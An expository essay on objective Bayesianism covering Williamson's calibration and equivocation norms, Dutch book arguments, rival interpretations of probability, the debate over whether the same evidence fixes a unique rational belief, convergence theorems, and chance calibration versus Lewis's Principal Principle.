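# Objective Bayesianism about probability and causality

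## What it means for a probability to be mental yet objective

Objective Bayesianism holds that a probability is a rational degree of belief, and that people with the same evidence should have the same degrees of belief, or very nearly. A degree of belief is how strongly someone believes a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the best-known version, people should fit their beliefs to the chances and frequencies they know of, then adopt the least committed of the beliefs that still fit, as measured by a quantity called entropy. The philosopher Jon Williamson has worked out such a version in detail and extended it to causality, so that causal claims also express beliefs that evidence makes rational. According to *Invariant Equivocation*, a paper on what makes a belief uncommitted, objective Bayesianism remains a minority view, and its few advocates disagree among themselves.

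Williamson (2005) points out in *Philosophies of Probability* that people use the word "Bayesian" for the interpretation of probability as rational degree of belief, for a learning rule called conditionalisation (on learning E, the new belief in A should equal the old belief in A given E), and for any use of Bayes' theorem. One can hold the interpretation without the rule, as Williamson does.

At first the view sounds contradictory, because it is hard to see how a probability that belongs to someone's state of mind could be wrong. Psillos and Stergiou (2024), in *Probability and Induction*, use an example from Patrick Maher to distinguish two senses of "probability". Someone knows that a coin has either two heads or two tails, but has no idea which. Asked for the probability that it lands heads, they could naturally answer "either 0 or 1" or "a half". The first answer is about the coin, and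 it stays the same whatever anyone finds out. The second is about what the available evidence supports, and it changes to 1 as soon as somebody glimpses a head on one side.

Suppose a person who has seen neither side of the coin is 0.9 sure of heads. Even if the coin has two heads and the guess is right, the objective Bayesian counts the 0.9 as a mistake, because nothing in the person's evidence favours heads. The mistake is that the belief doesn't fit the evidence. A detective can likewise be wrong to feel certain of the butler's guilt even when the butler did it.

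### Probability functions and bets

Every interpretation of probability has to give meaning to the same mathematics. In the simplest setting, a probability function gives each possible outcome a number that is at least 0, and the numbers for a complete list of mutually exclusive outcomes add up to 1. Williamson illustrates this with the age of a vehicle and whether it broke down in the last year.

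| Age of vehicle | Broke down | Did not break down | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 years | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 3 to 10 years | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Over 10 years | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Total | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

The conditional probability of A given B is the probability of both together divided by the probability of B:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided P(B) is above 0.

So the probability of a breakdown, given that the vehicle is over ten years old, is 0.35/0.45, or about 0.78. This differs from the probability that a vehicle is over ten years old, given that it broke down, which is 0.35/0.60, or about 0.58.

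The table does not specify what 0.35 means. It could be a share of the vehicles on the road or someone's confidence about one particular car. The axioms do not determine these numbers either, since any non-negative entries that sum to 1 satisfy them.

Bayesians interpret probabilities as degrees of belief. They usually explain these degrees through bets, an idea that Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed in the 1920s and 1930s. An agent believes a proposition to degree q if she is prepared to pay qS for a bet that returns S if the proposition is true and nothing otherwise. The number q is her betting quotient. She has to name it before she learns the stake S, which may be negative. If it is negative, she acts as the bookmaker, taking the payment and owing the return if the proposition is true. Not knowing which side of the bet she will be on gives her a reason not to set q too high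 or too low.

If she names 0.6 for snow tomorrow and 0.5 for no snow, her opponent can set both stakes at £1. She pays 60p and 50p, wins exactly one of the bets and gets £1 back, so she loses 10p whatever the weather. If she names 0.4 and 0.5 instead, the opponent can set both stakes at minus £1, so that she collects 90p and then pays out £1. A set of stakes that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. She can avoid one only if her quotients are non-negative and sum to 1 over any complete list of exclusive outcomes, that is, only if they form a probability function. If it is irrational to leave oneself open to a certain loss, then rational degrees of belief are probabilities.

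The fact that incoherent quotients expose an agent to a Dutch book is a reason to avoid them only if coherent quotients do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) supplies the step the argument still needs, John Kemeny's 1955 proof that nobody can make a Dutch book against an agent whose quotients obey the axioms.

The link between belief and betting is less reliable. People may refuse to bet, or name one price for buying and another for selling. A pound matters more to a poor person than to a billionaire, and a large bet on sleeping well tonight may keep the bettor awake. The usual solution is to ask what price the agent considers fair, whether or not she would trade at it, and to measure the stakes in utility instead of money.

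Even with the repair, the conclusion is modest. The argument rules out assigning 0.6 to snow and 0.5 to no snow, but it allows 0.99 for snow and 0.01 for no snow, even in July.

### Mental or physical, subjective or objective

Williamson distinguishes mental from physical probabilities, and subjective from objective ones. A probability is mental if it is a feature of an agent's state of mind, and otherwise physical. It is subjective if two agents with the same evidence can disagree about its value without either being wrong, and otherwise objective. A degree of belief can therefore be objective in Williamson's sense, though not in the ordinary sense, where "objective" often means "out there in the world". The philosophers Karl Popper and Donald Gillies, who favour physical interpretations, use "objective" for what Williamson calls physical, with the awkward result that objective Bayesianism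 doesn't count as objective.

The frequency interpretation, which Richard von Mises developed most fully, defines probability as the limit of a proportion in an endless series of observations. In a series of vehicles checked for breakdowns, for example, the probability of a breakdown is the limit that the proportion of breakdowns approaches. Von Mises assumed that this limit exists and that no gambling system, meaning no computable rule for choosing which observations to bet on, picks out a subseries with a different limit. In Popper's propensity interpretation, the probability belongs instead to the repeatable experiment behind the series, and the experiment has a tendency to produce the frequency.

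Neither account directly assigns a probability to a single case. The car with registration AB01 CDE belongs to the class of ten-year-old cars, the class of cars kept in London and many others, and the breakdown rate may differ between these classes. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Popper later held that a single event does have a probability of its own, a chance, which the whole physical situation at the time fixes whether or not anyone knows it. On this view, AB01 CDE has a definite probability of breaking down, but that probability is hard to measure because there may be few other cars in the same relevant conditions to count.

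Bayesian probabilities apply to single cases without this trouble, because one can have a degree of belief about this car as easily as about cars in general.

| Interpretation | What has a probability | Mental or physical | Subjective or objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Outcomes in a long series | Physical | Objective |
| Propensity | Outcomes of a repeatable experiment | Physical | Objective |
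| Chance | Single events | Usually physical | Objective |
| Subjective Bayesian | Single propositions | Mental | Subjective |
| Objective Bayesian | Single propositions | Mental | Objective |

Chance is only "usually" physical because some objective Bayesians define it in terms of rational belief. No view in the table is both physical and subjective. Such a view would be odd, because if a probability is a feature of the world, then when two people disagree about it, at least one is mistaken.

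The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead divides probability into the support that evidence gives a hypothesis, the confidence an agent has in it, and physical probability. Objective Bayesianism falls between the first two, since it is about the confidence an agent ought to have given the evidence.

### Two grades of objectivity

For objective Bayesians, the right probability depends on the evidence a person has. Two doctors who have seen different test results may give the same diagnosis different probabilities and both be rational. If they pool their results and still disagree, the objective Bayesian thinks at least one of them has made a mistake. This objectivity is evidence-relative, meaning that everyone who shares the same evidence is required to agree. John Maynard Keynes compared probability with distance, which depends on where it is measured from but is not a matter of opinion.

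Full objectivity is stronger because it requires one correct answer whatever evidence anyone has. Some probabilities do seem to be fully objective, such as Williamson's example of the probability that an atom of cobalt-60 will decay within five years. He adds that this probability can change over time. It may be a little under 0.5 today, but it is 1 once the atom has decayed within the period.

The thesis that evidence determines rational belief requires only that probabilities be objective relative to the evidence. For Maher's coin, the fully objective probability is 0 or 1, but a person who has not seen the coin cannot be blamed for failing to believe the correct value.

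How much the thesis demands depends on what counts as evidence. Here, evidence covers everything the agent may take for granted when forming beliefs. Oliveira (2010), in a review of Williamson's book *In Defence of Objective Bayesianism*, finds this notion strikingly broad because it includes whatever the agent grants, justifiably or not, and so can change with the setting. A father may take his daughter's word at home for something he could not take for granted as a juror. Two people can therefore sit through the same trial and have different evidence. People who take the same falsehood for granted ought to agree, though they may all be badly mistaken.

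### Three Bayesian positions

All Bayesians accept that rational degrees of belief are probabilities, but they disagree about what else rationality requires. Williamson illustrates the disagreement by asking how strongly someone should believe that it will snow if all they know about tomorrow's weather is that the frequency of snow on such days is between 0.2 and 0.3.

Strict subjective Bayesianism allows any degree of belief in snow from 0 to 1, so long as the degrees of belief in snow and no snow add up to 1. Someone who knows the frequency and believes in snow to degree 0.9 breaks no rule. De Finetti held this view, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that it permits states of mind we would ordinarily call crazy. Its defenders reply that such opinions do not last, because people who learn by conditionalisation will converge as they gather evidence.

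Theorems to this effect hold only under certain conditions. De Finetti's result assumes that the agent treats a sequence of cases as exchangeable, so that only the number of successes matters, not their order. Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir drop that assumption and instead require that the agents give probability 0 to the same things. Williamson objects that if degrees of belief are up to the individual, there is no reason to expect either condition to hold. Even if one did, convergence in the long run would do little to settle the probability of snow tomorrow.

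Empirically based subjective Bayesianism adds the calibration norm, which requires belief to fit the evidence about chances. The 0.9 is now irrational. Any number from 0.2 to 0.3 is acceptable, so two people can settle on 0.21 and 0.29 without either being irrational.

Objective Bayesianism accepts calibration and adds the equivocation norm, that belief should be no more committed than the evidence requires. With two possible outcomes and no evidence, the least committed degree of belief is a half. The known frequency rules out a half, so everyone's degree of belief should be 0.3, the closest permitted number. Although 0.3 is at the edge of the interval, a compromise such as 0.25 would lean further towards "no snow" than the evidence requires.

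Most of the controversy is about the step from the interval to the single number. Williamson concedes that the evidence cannot favour 0.3 over 0.25, because every belief that fits the evidence is equally warranted by it. If 0.3 is the better belief, the reason must lie outside the evidence, and he looks for it mainly in the risks of acting on bold beliefs.

Williamson has also loosened the claim that there is only one answer. In 2005 he held that evidence uniquely determines rational belief, at least when the number of possibilities is finite. He rejects this idea in *Objective Bayesianism*, a later summary of his position. As Oliveira reports, the 2010 book requires only that beliefs equivocate sufficiently, and what is sufficient can vary with the agent's purposes. Someone who believes to degree 0.299 that it will snow may then be as rational as someone who believes it to degree 0.3. Some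 slack is hard to avoid, because if the evidence put the frequency strictly below 0.3, there would be no highest permitted degree of belief to choose.

### From Bernoulli to Williamson

Jakob Bernoulli already applied both norms in *Ars Conjectandi* (1713). Three ships leave port, and news arrives that one of them has sunk. Bernoulli wrote that, going by number alone, each ship is equally likely to be the lost one. But he remembers that one was rotten with age, poorly rigged and under an inexperienced captain, so he thinks it is the most likely to have sunk. Williamson concludes that knowledge overrides symmetry when the two conflict.

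Pierre-Simon Laplace defined the probability of an event as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of all cases, provided we are equally undecided about the cases. Laplace was a determinist who saw no chance in nature, so for him probability had to be relative partly to our ignorance and partly to our knowledge. He also gave a rule for learning from experience. After N successes and no failures, the probability of another success is (N + 1)/(N + 2), so after ten successes it is 11/12. A lasting difficulty with the definition is that it is unclear what being equally undecided could mean, other than giving the cases equal probability.

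Keynes, in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), made probability a branch of logic. On his account, premises can partially entail a conclusion, and the degree of entailment is the degree of belief in the conclusion that the premises make rational. What is probable given certain facts is therefore not "subject to human caprice" (quoted in Psillos and Stergiou). Keynes named the principle of indifference, which gives alternatives equal probability when there is no known reason to prefer one, and he restricted it to alternatives that cannot be split into others of the same kind. He also thought that many probabilities have no numerical value. Ramsey replied that he could not perceive Keynes's logical relations and would need an argument to believe in them, and he developed his theory of subjective probability as an alternative.

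Rudolf Carnap tried to supply the relations Ramsey had found missing by constructing them explicitly for simple formal languages. In a world of three individuals, each of which either has or lacks a property F, there are eight complete descriptions. If each description has a weight of 1/8, learning that one individual has F leaves the probability that another has it at 1/2, so observing some individuals teaches us nothing about the others. Carnap instead divided the weight equally among the possible totals (none, one, two or all three have F), and then equally among the descriptions that share a total. The same observation then raises the probability from 1/2 to 2/3.

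But infinitely many other weightings also allow learning. Carnap later accepted a whole family of rules, with a parameter λ that governs how slowly belief responds to evidence. If six of ten observed balls are red and there are three possible colours, the probability that the next ball is red is (6 + λ/3)/(10 + λ), which is about 0.54 when λ is 3 and exactly 0.40 when λ is 30. Logic alone did not seem to determine λ, which weakened the hope of a single rational answer.

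Harold Jeffreys, a geophysicist, had meanwhile carried the logical view into practical statistics with his *Theory of Probability* of 1939, in which he looked for starting probabilities that stay the same however the unknown quantity is expressed. The physicist Edwin Jaynes gave the programme its modern form in 1957. His rule was to choose, from the probabilities that satisfy the constraints imposed by the evidence, those with the greatest entropy, a measure he borrowed from Claude Shannon's theory of information. This rule replaced the counting of equal cases and also works when the evidence favours some cases over others. Roger Rosenkrantz based a Bayesian philosophy of science on this principle in the 1970s, and insisted that two reasonable people with the same relevant data should agree on the probability of each rival hypothesis.

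Williamson gave known chances a central place in the theory, dropped conditionalisation as a basic rule, and applied the same pattern of thought to causes. He has also tried to separate his view from Keynes's, on the ground that the logical view leaves it mysterious how anyone could know the relations it describes. *On the proximity of the logical and 'Objective Bayesian' interpretations of probability* (2008) argues that the two positions are very close. They do justify the norms differently. Keynes appealed to an intuition of logical relations. According to Oliveira, Williamson's 2010 book bases the norms on what people use their beliefs for, defending the demand that beliefs be probabilities by appeal to betting, calibration by appeal to betting over the long run, and equivocation by appeal to caution.

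## Whether the same evidence requires the same beliefs

When objective Bayesians want everyone with the same evidence to have the same, or very nearly the same, degree of belief that it will snow tomorrow, they rely on the uniqueness thesis. *Permission to Believe* (Schoenfield 2014) states it as the claim that, for any body of evidence E and any proposition P, only one attitude towards P is consistent with being rational and having E. For a Bayesian, the attitude is a degree of belief. Permissivists deny the thesis, but *Permissivism* (Smith 2023) notes that they can still agree that some cases allow only one rational attitude, such as whether a fair coin will land tails.

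Meacham (2013), in *Impermissive Bayesianism*, splits Uniqueness into two claims. If people learn by conditionalisation, what someone should believe now depends only on her evidence and her prior, meaning her degrees of belief before she had any evidence. Uniqueness then holds if each agent has only one permissible prior and the same prior is permissible for all agents. One can accept either claim without the other. If each juror in a trial has only one rational prior, but the priors differ between jurors, two of them can rationally disagree about the verdict on the same evidence. This is interpersonal permissivism, and according to Smith it is the only form of permissivism that most philosophers who believe in several rational ways of weighing evidence accept.

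Strictly speaking, Williamson's later position is permissive too, but it allows only a tiny range of degrees of belief. An empirically based subjectivist allows a much wider range, which runs all the way from 0 to 1 when the evidence has no bearing on the chances. An argument for uniqueness therefore helps Williamson if it shows that the range should be narrow, even if it doesn't show that only one degree of belief is rational.

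### What subjectivists deny

Ramsey gave the classic case against uniqueness in "Truth and Probability" (1926). His main criticism of Keynes was that "there really do not seem to be any such things" as the probability relations Keynes described. Keynes thought that people could perceive at least some of them. Ramsey could not, and he suspected that others couldn't either, because they agreed so little about which relation held between any two propositions. He argued that any definite degree of support should be easy to see between propositions as simple as "this is red" and "that is red", yet nobody claims to know it. People do agree on the general laws by which probabilities add and multiply. Ramsey found this suspicious, as if everyone knew the laws of geometry but no one could tell a round object from a square one. He thought that when people estimate how probable some premises make a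 conclusion, they are asking how strongly they would believe it if the premises were all they knew.

Keynes accepted much of Ramsey's criticism. In his 1931 review of Ramsey's essays, he agreed that the calculus of probability only keeps a person's degrees of belief consistent, though he thought Ramsey had not quite managed to distinguish rational degrees of belief from belief in general. The criticism is less damaging to Williamson, who calculates a degree of belief from stated evidence by a stated rule and does not claim to perceive relations between propositions. But Ramsey's demand for an argument applies equally to a rule that assigns a number to "that is red".

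De Finetti wrote in the preface to his *Theory of Probability* (1974) that "probability does not exist", meaning outside people's minds. *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World* (Dawid 2004) explains that de Finetti gave meaning only to observable events and quantities, and measured a person's uncertainty about them using devices such as bets. He required only that the person avoid a Dutch book. Leonard Savage reached a similar position in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) by starting from preferences. He proved that if someone's choices among uncertain prospects obey certain axioms, she chooses as though she had a single probability function and maximised expected utility. The axioms govern how her preferences fit together, and two people can satisfy all of them with different probabilities. Savage accepted that reasonable people with the same evidence may differ.

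Colin Howson compares probability with deductive logic. Logic can show that beliefs are inconsistent or that a conclusion follows from premises, but it doesn't supply the premises. For Howson, the probability axioms are likewise a test of consistency, and a prior is a kind of premise. One can accept the comparison and still think that rationality requires more than consistency. Empirically based subjectivists already think so, because they require beliefs to fit known frequencies. They therefore can't reject the equivocation norm merely because it goes beyond consistency.

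Permissivists also object to the precision that uniqueness requires. Schoenfield asks what could make one real number the right degree of belief that more than three hundred elephants exist. It is just as hard to accept that anyone could work out by reason alone that 28 black ravens, but not 27, justify believing that all ravens are black. Principles such as "infer to the best explanation" are too coarse to settle such matters, so a defender of uniqueness seems to need a great many facts about rational belief that nothing explains. Smith mentions that defenders could soften the thesis by saying that the evidence sometimes requires an interval such as 0.4 to 0.6, though many of them distrust interval-valued beliefs. Objective Bayesians can answer more directly that the maximum entropy principle yields a number once the evidence and the possibilities are explicit. To press the objection against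 them, permissivists need a separate reason to reject that principle.

Everyday cases seem to favour the permissivists. Schoenfield borrows one from Gideon Rosen, in which palaeontologists examine the same evidence and still disagree about what killed the dinosaurs. Alvin Goldman has pointed out that people rarely share all their evidence, so each expert may be responding correctly to slightly different evidence. Schoenfield replies that the remaining differences, such as where the experts grew up or buy their groceries, have nothing to do with dinosaurs. If we counted them as relevant, we could no longer explain why a palaeontologist is a better judge of the question than a philosopher who has more evidence of this kind.

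Objective Bayesians can resist this reply better than most, since for them evidence includes everything a person may take for granted, and two experts may well take different things for granted about how to read a fossil bed. But the more they count as evidence, the less often two people have the same evidence, and the less often the uniqueness thesis requires any two actual people to agree.

Smith recounts a cleaner counterexample from Matthew Kopec. A scientist with a reliable mind-reading device will put a cat in a box only if you come to believe that he will. Whichever belief you form will be true, so either seems rational. This is a good counterexample to the thesis as Schoenfield states it, but it works only because the belief makes itself true, which an opinion about snow does not do.

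### The charge of arbitrariness

The present debate goes back to Roger White's "Epistemic Permissiveness" (2005). White imagines a juror whose evidence, if permissivists are right, makes it rational to believe the defendant guilty and also rational to believe him innocent. She could spend weeks weighing the evidence, or she could pick at random between two pills, one that causes belief in guilt and one that causes belief in innocence. Both methods leave her with a belief that the evidence permits, so a permissivist seems to have no reason to call weighing the evidence a better way to reach the truth. Since it plainly is better, White concludes that the evidence can't permit both beliefs.

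Schoenfield's answer relies on epistemic standards, her term for the way a person gets from evidence to belief and which the person trusts to lead to the truth. For a Bayesian, these standards are the prior. A pill that changes the juror's belief but not her standards may give her a belief that conflicts with them. A pill that also changes her standards would replace them with ones she trusts less. She therefore has a reason to refuse either pill. The juror cannot justify her standards without relying on them, but neither can a believer in uniqueness who claims to have the one rational set.

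This explains why the juror need not regard her own belief as arbitrary, but it is less help to anyone else. Schoenfield grants that the pill and the evidence may look equally good from a neutral standpoint. The public is in roughly that position when two equally rational experts disagree.

White argues that the same evidence cannot support both guilt and innocence. Meacham replies that what evidence supports depends on what else a person believes. A red light should make someone more confident that a machine is working if they think the light means it is working, and less confident if they think the light signals a fault. Two people who share all their evidence can differ in the same way if they have different priors, and ruling this out assumes uniqueness. White also argues that if both beliefs were rational, there would be nothing wrong with switching between them at will. Meacham replies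 that permissive Bayesians accept conditionalisation, which forbids switching without new evidence.

Meacham observes that misleading evidence can also lead someone with the one rational prior far from the truth. Uniqueness does better if we judge a set of norms by the least accurate belief it allows, and worse if we judge by the most accurate.

These replies move the arbitrariness to the choice of prior without removing it. Conditionalisation ties a permissive Bayesian to her prior once she has one, but it gives her no reason to have started with that prior instead of another. White can still ask his question about that choice, but uniqueness is also hardest to believe for priors. Meacham describes an agent who has just come into existence with no evidence, and wonders how reason could require her to have a particular degree of belief that there are several thousand chickens nearby.

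Thomas Kelly's reply to White starts from William James's remark that we want both to believe truths and to avoid errors, and that these aims can conflict. Horowitz's *Epistemic Value and the “Jamesian Goals”* illustrates this with two people who have the same evidence about an election. The one who cares more about believing the truth is 0.7 sure that the Democrat will win, while the one who cares more about avoiding error is 0.6 sure. Kelly suggests that both may be reasonable, given their aims.

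Horowitz argues that this fails for degrees of belief, at least on the usual way of measuring their accuracy. Suppose the penalty for a degree of belief x is the square of its distance from the truth, so that it is (1 − x)² if the Democrat wins and x² otherwise. Someone who is 0.6 sure of a win expects a penalty of

0.6(1 − x)² + 0.4x².

This expected penalty is 0.24 when x is 0.6 and 0.25 when x is 0.7, and no value of x gives a lower one than 0.6. Other standard measures penalise errors differently, but under all of them a person expects her own degree of belief to do best. So if a change in her aims is represented as a change from one such measure to another, it gives her no reason to move from 0.6 to 0.7. James's remark applies better to plain belief, where caution can be a reason to suspend judgment. Using attitudes to risk to choose the prior itself avoids this particular objection.

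The dispute is still active. Horowitz, Dogramaci and Schoenfield (2023), in *Are You Now, Or Have You Ever Been, An Impermissivist?*, count more than 80 papers since White's, and argue both sides themselves. *A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support* challenges permissivists to explain why some cases allow a choice of attitudes and others don't. Empirically based subjectivists can explain at least some cases, since on their view there is a choice wherever the known chances only restrict a degree of belief to an interval.

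### Agreement in science and in the long run

Williamson's argument from science begins with how Bayesian statisticians work, which is to choose a prior, collect data and conditionalise. Suppose two researchers agree that a trial result is ten times as probable if a drug works as if it does not. If one began with a degree of belief of 0.5 that the drug works and the other with 0.01, they end at 0.91 and 0.09. Although they have seen the same trial, their conclusions are far apart because their priors were. Williamson thinks scientists cannot tolerate this, because evidence, not whim, should settle a disagreement about a hypothesis.

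The researchers do agree that the trial supports the drug by a factor of ten. *Extreme Permissivism Revisited* defends a claim of this sort, that it is an objective matter whether evidence is more likely if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Scientists could publish the factor and leave readers to combine it with their own priors. That would be enough if objectivity only required agreement about whether the evidence supports a hypothesis, but a health service could not decide from the factor alone whether to buy the drug. Williamson still admits that the argument is inconclusive. A subjectivist can reply that scientists have overestimated how objective their work is and should state their subjective assumptions openly.

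Subjectivists also reply, more ambitiously, that the researchers will come to agree if they keep collecting evidence. De Finetti's version of this reply depends on exchangeability, which for coin tosses means that the probability a person gives a finite pattern depends only on how many heads and tails it contains. For example, the person must give heads, tails, heads on the first three tosses the same probability as tails, heads, heads on the third, fourth and fifth.

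De Finetti proved that anyone with exchangeable beliefs about an endless series believes just as if the coin had a fixed but unknown probability of heads, θ, with the tosses independent of one another given θ. If f is the density that describes her uncertainty about θ, her probability for a particular series of n tosses with h heads is

P = ∫ θ^h (1 − θ)^(n − h) f(θ) dθ, with θ running from 0 to 1.

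This can be true of her even if she does not believe in physical probabilities. She can take θ to be the limit of the proportion of heads. De Finetti's theorem implies that she is certain that this limit exists and that her predictions will approach it as she conditionalises on more tosses.

A beta distribution makes the arithmetic easy. Its density is proportional to θ^(a − 1)(1 − θ)^(b − 1), and the numbers a and b behave like heads and tails that the person has already counted. After h heads in n tosses, her degree of belief that the next toss will land heads is

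(a + h)/(a + b + n).

Laplace's rule is the case where a and b are both 1. Suppose Alice starts with a = 8 and b = 2, Ben with a = 2 and b = 8, and Clara with a = 800 and b = 200, and the coin lands heads six times in every ten.

| Tosses | Heads | Alice | Ben | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 60 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 1,000 | 600 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

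After n tosses, the gap between Alice and Ben is 6/(10 + n), so it shrinks from 0.6 to less than 0.006 over a thousand tosses. Neither had to give up a prior or accept anyone else's norms. This is an impressive result for a subjectivist, and much scientific agreement probably comes about this way.

Clara's case shows how little it guarantees in the short run. She starts with the same degree of belief as Alice but holds it more firmly, and after a thousand tosses her degree of belief is still 0.1 above those of the other two. If her a and b were a hundred times larger, it would hardly have moved. For any number of tosses, some coherent prior leaves its owner as far, or nearly as far, from Ben as she was at the start.

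David's case is worse because he is certain that the coin is fair and the tosses independent. His beliefs are therefore exchangeable, but his probability of heads stays at 0.5 however many heads he sees. He is also certain that the proportion of heads will approach a half, so he expects his predictions to do well. Dawid points out more generally that the "probability 1" in de Finetti's theorem is the person's own probability. Coherent people with exchangeable beliefs must be certain that the proportion of heads will converge, but their certainty does not guarantee that it will.

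Gaifman and Snir's 1982 theorem does not assume exchangeability, but it requires unrestricted evidence and people who give probability 0 to the same things. David and Alice don't meet the second requirement, because David gives probability 0 to the proportion settling anywhere other than a half, while Alice gives this outcome probability 1.

Forbidding people to give probability 0 to anything logically possible would not secure this agreement, because, as Williamson points out, the probability axioms do not always allow this. At most ten mutually exclusive possibilities can each have a probability of 0.1 or more, at most a hundred can have 0.01 or more, and so on, so one could put all the possibilities with probability above 0 in a numbered list. No such list can include every infinite sequence of heads and tails, so some sequences must have probability 0, and coherent people can differ about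 which.

Meacham, who is friendly to permissivism, adds that all such theorems need substantial assumptions about the evidence, such as that it is true and can discriminate between the hypotheses. In *Objectivity and Bias*, Belot examines problems for which no method can guarantee convergence to the truth, and argues that in some of these problems Bayesians cannot be properly humble about their chances of success. He thinks defenders of uniqueness can avoid incoherence in these cases only by making epistemology a "curiously limited enterprise", and he does not conclude that uniqueness is the remedy.

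### Agreement by convention

Williamson concedes that people who need to agree before the evidence makes them agree might do so by adopting a common rule. He compares this with driving in Britain, where everyone keeps left because they all need to use the same side of the road, not because left is the correct side. A choice among beliefs that fit the evidence would likewise be objective only by convention, unless some reason outside the evidence favoured one of them.

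The argument from efficiency faces the same difficulty. Builders of expert systems, which are programs that reproduce a specialist's judgment, found that it took far too long to ask experts for their degrees of belief and then check the answers for consistency, a problem computer scientists call Feigenbaum's bottleneck. Williamson expects the same trouble throughout science if researchers rely on personal probabilities. They can skip the interviews if they calculate degrees of belief from the evidence instead, and he notes that many Bayesian statisticians already use standard uncommitted priors to save work. But the calculations can also be slow when there are many variables, and even when they are quick, other rules are just as quick. For example, everyone could follow the rule "Take the lowest frequency of snow that the evidence allows" and believe in snow to degree 0.2, also without interviews.

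Dogramaci and Horowitz argued in 2016 that uniqueness explains why we criticise one another's reasoning. If everyone reasons by the same rules, I can rely on your conclusion much as if I had drawn it myself from your evidence. But a shared convention would also provide this benefit.

The mathematical derivations of the maximum entropy principle also cannot establish that the same evidence requires the same beliefs. Duersch and Catanach (2019), in *Generalizing Information to the Evolution of Rational Belief*, list the axioms from which John Shore and Rodney Johnson derived the principle, and the first is that the result of updating a belief should be unique. Such a proof may show which answer to give if there has to be only one, but a permissivist will reject the first axiom.

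Williamson goes beyond convention for a practical reason, the danger of acting on bold beliefs, and this reason narrows the range of beliefs the evidence leaves open. Quanbeck and Worsnip (2025), in *A Permissivist Alternative to Encroachment*, use a similar division between evidence and practical reasons to explain why moral and practical considerations sometimes seem to affect what we ought to believe. An objective Bayesian who argues this way can accept much of what permissivists say about evidence, provided that caution does favour the least committed belief.

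## Fitting belief to known chances and frequencies

An objective Bayesian can use caution to choose only among beliefs that fit the evidence, so they first need the calibration norm to determine which beliefs fit.

Bernoulli's example of three ships shows how this norm works together with the equivocation norm. One of the ships has been lost, and one of the three was rotten and badly commanded. Suppose Bernoulli has records of similar losses, and in half of them the ship in the worst condition was the one that sank. Calibration then requires him to believe to degree 1/2 that the rotten ship is the one lost. Nothing in his evidence distinguishes the other two, so equivocation requires him to divide the remaining 1/2 equally between them, giving each 1/4.

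### Chance Calibration

Evidence about a chance often conflicts. Williamson imagines a penny that looks symmetrical, which suggests a chance of heads of 0.5. It has landed heads in 47 of 100 tosses, which suggests 0.47, and the mint estimates that its pennies land heads with a frequency of 0.45. Williamson treats these as conflicting reports about one chance. He thinks any degree of belief in heads from 0.45 to 0.5 is reasonable, including 0.48, which none of the reports gives, but that 0.9 is not.

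His general rule, Chance Calibration, applies to whole probability functions. Wallmann and Williamson (2020), in *The Principal Principle and subjective Bayesianism*, give a version of it that amounts to this: if the evidence implies that the present chance function lies in a certain set, the agent's belief function should lie in the convex hull of that set. The chance function gives each proposition its present chance. The convex hull contains the members of the set and all their mixtures, where a mixture of two functions P and Q has the form

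λP + (1 − λ)Q, with λ between 0 and 1.

Mixing 0.45 and 0.5 with λ = 0.4 gives 0.48. For a single proposition, the hull is the interval from the lowest permitted chance to the highest.

A degree of belief of 0.48 is allowed even if the chance must be either 0.45 or 0.5, for a reason that has to do with betting. Williamson defends calibration on the ground that people should avoid avoidable losses in the long run, as Landes, Wallmann and Williamson (2021) mention in *The Principal Principle, admissibility, and normal informal standards of what is reasonable*. Someone who believes in heads to degree 0.6 will pay 60p for a bet on heads that returns £1. An opponent who keeps selling her such bets can expect to gain 15p a bet if the chance is 0.45 and 10p if it is 0.5. If her degree of belief is 0.48, he can expect to gain by selling if the chance is 0.45 but to lose if it is 0.5, and buying bets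 from her has the opposite results. No strategy lets him expect to gain in both cases. The same is true of every belief function in the hull, because the expected return on a bet under a mixture is the same mixture of the expected returns, so the argument gives no reason to prefer one point in the hull to another.

Chance Calibration also leaves open how to get from data to a set of chances. If a bent coin lands heads 20 times in a hundred, a standard 95% confidence interval for its chance of heads runs from about 0.12 to 0.28, and a 99% interval from about 0.10 to 0.30. Williamson leaves the choice of interval to statistical theory and accepts that it may depend on how bad it would be to exclude the true chance. Two people who have seen the same tosses but have different things at stake could then end up with degrees of belief of 0.28 and 0.30, even if both equivocate as far as they can,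 so calibration brings back some of the freedom that objective Bayesians want to remove.

### Lewis's Principal Principle

Philosophers more often state the link between chance and belief as David Lewis did in 1980. His Principal Principle is about a reasonable prior. It requires that

P(A | X and E) = x,

where X is the proposition that the chance of A at some time is x, and E is any other information that is compatible with X and "admissible" at that time. Wroński, Gyenis and Cocchiaro (2025), in *Formal consistency of the principal principle revisited*, quote Lewis's explanation that admissible information affects belief about an outcome only by affecting belief about its chance. The record of a coin's past tosses is admissible. A reliable message from the future that the coin lands heads is not, because anyone who had it should ignore the chance. Lewis counted facts about the past and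 present as admissible, at least as a rule, but he never defined the term exactly. A lot depends on it, since the principle is empty if nothing is admissible and contradictory if everything is.

For someone who learns by conditionalisation, the Principal Principle and Chance Calibration largely agree. If she is 0.6 sure that the penny's chance of heads is 0.45 and 0.4 sure that it is 0.5, the Principal Principle gives her a degree of belief in heads of 0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.47, which is inside the hull, as Chance Calibration requires.

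Williamson prefers Chance Calibration partly because Lewis's Principal Principle constrains only conditional probabilities in a prior. The principle affects what people with evidence should believe only if their beliefs must equal those conditional probabilities, a requirement Williamson rejects because it can conflict with the maximum entropy principle. He also objects that the Principal Principle applies only to agents who have degrees of belief about chances. Someone who learns that a penny's chance of heads is 0.47 should believe in heads to degree 0.47, even if she has never assigned a probability to "the chance of heads is 0.47". Williamson wants to leave out such propositions where possible, because each new yes-or-no proposition can double the number of possibilities an agent has to consider.

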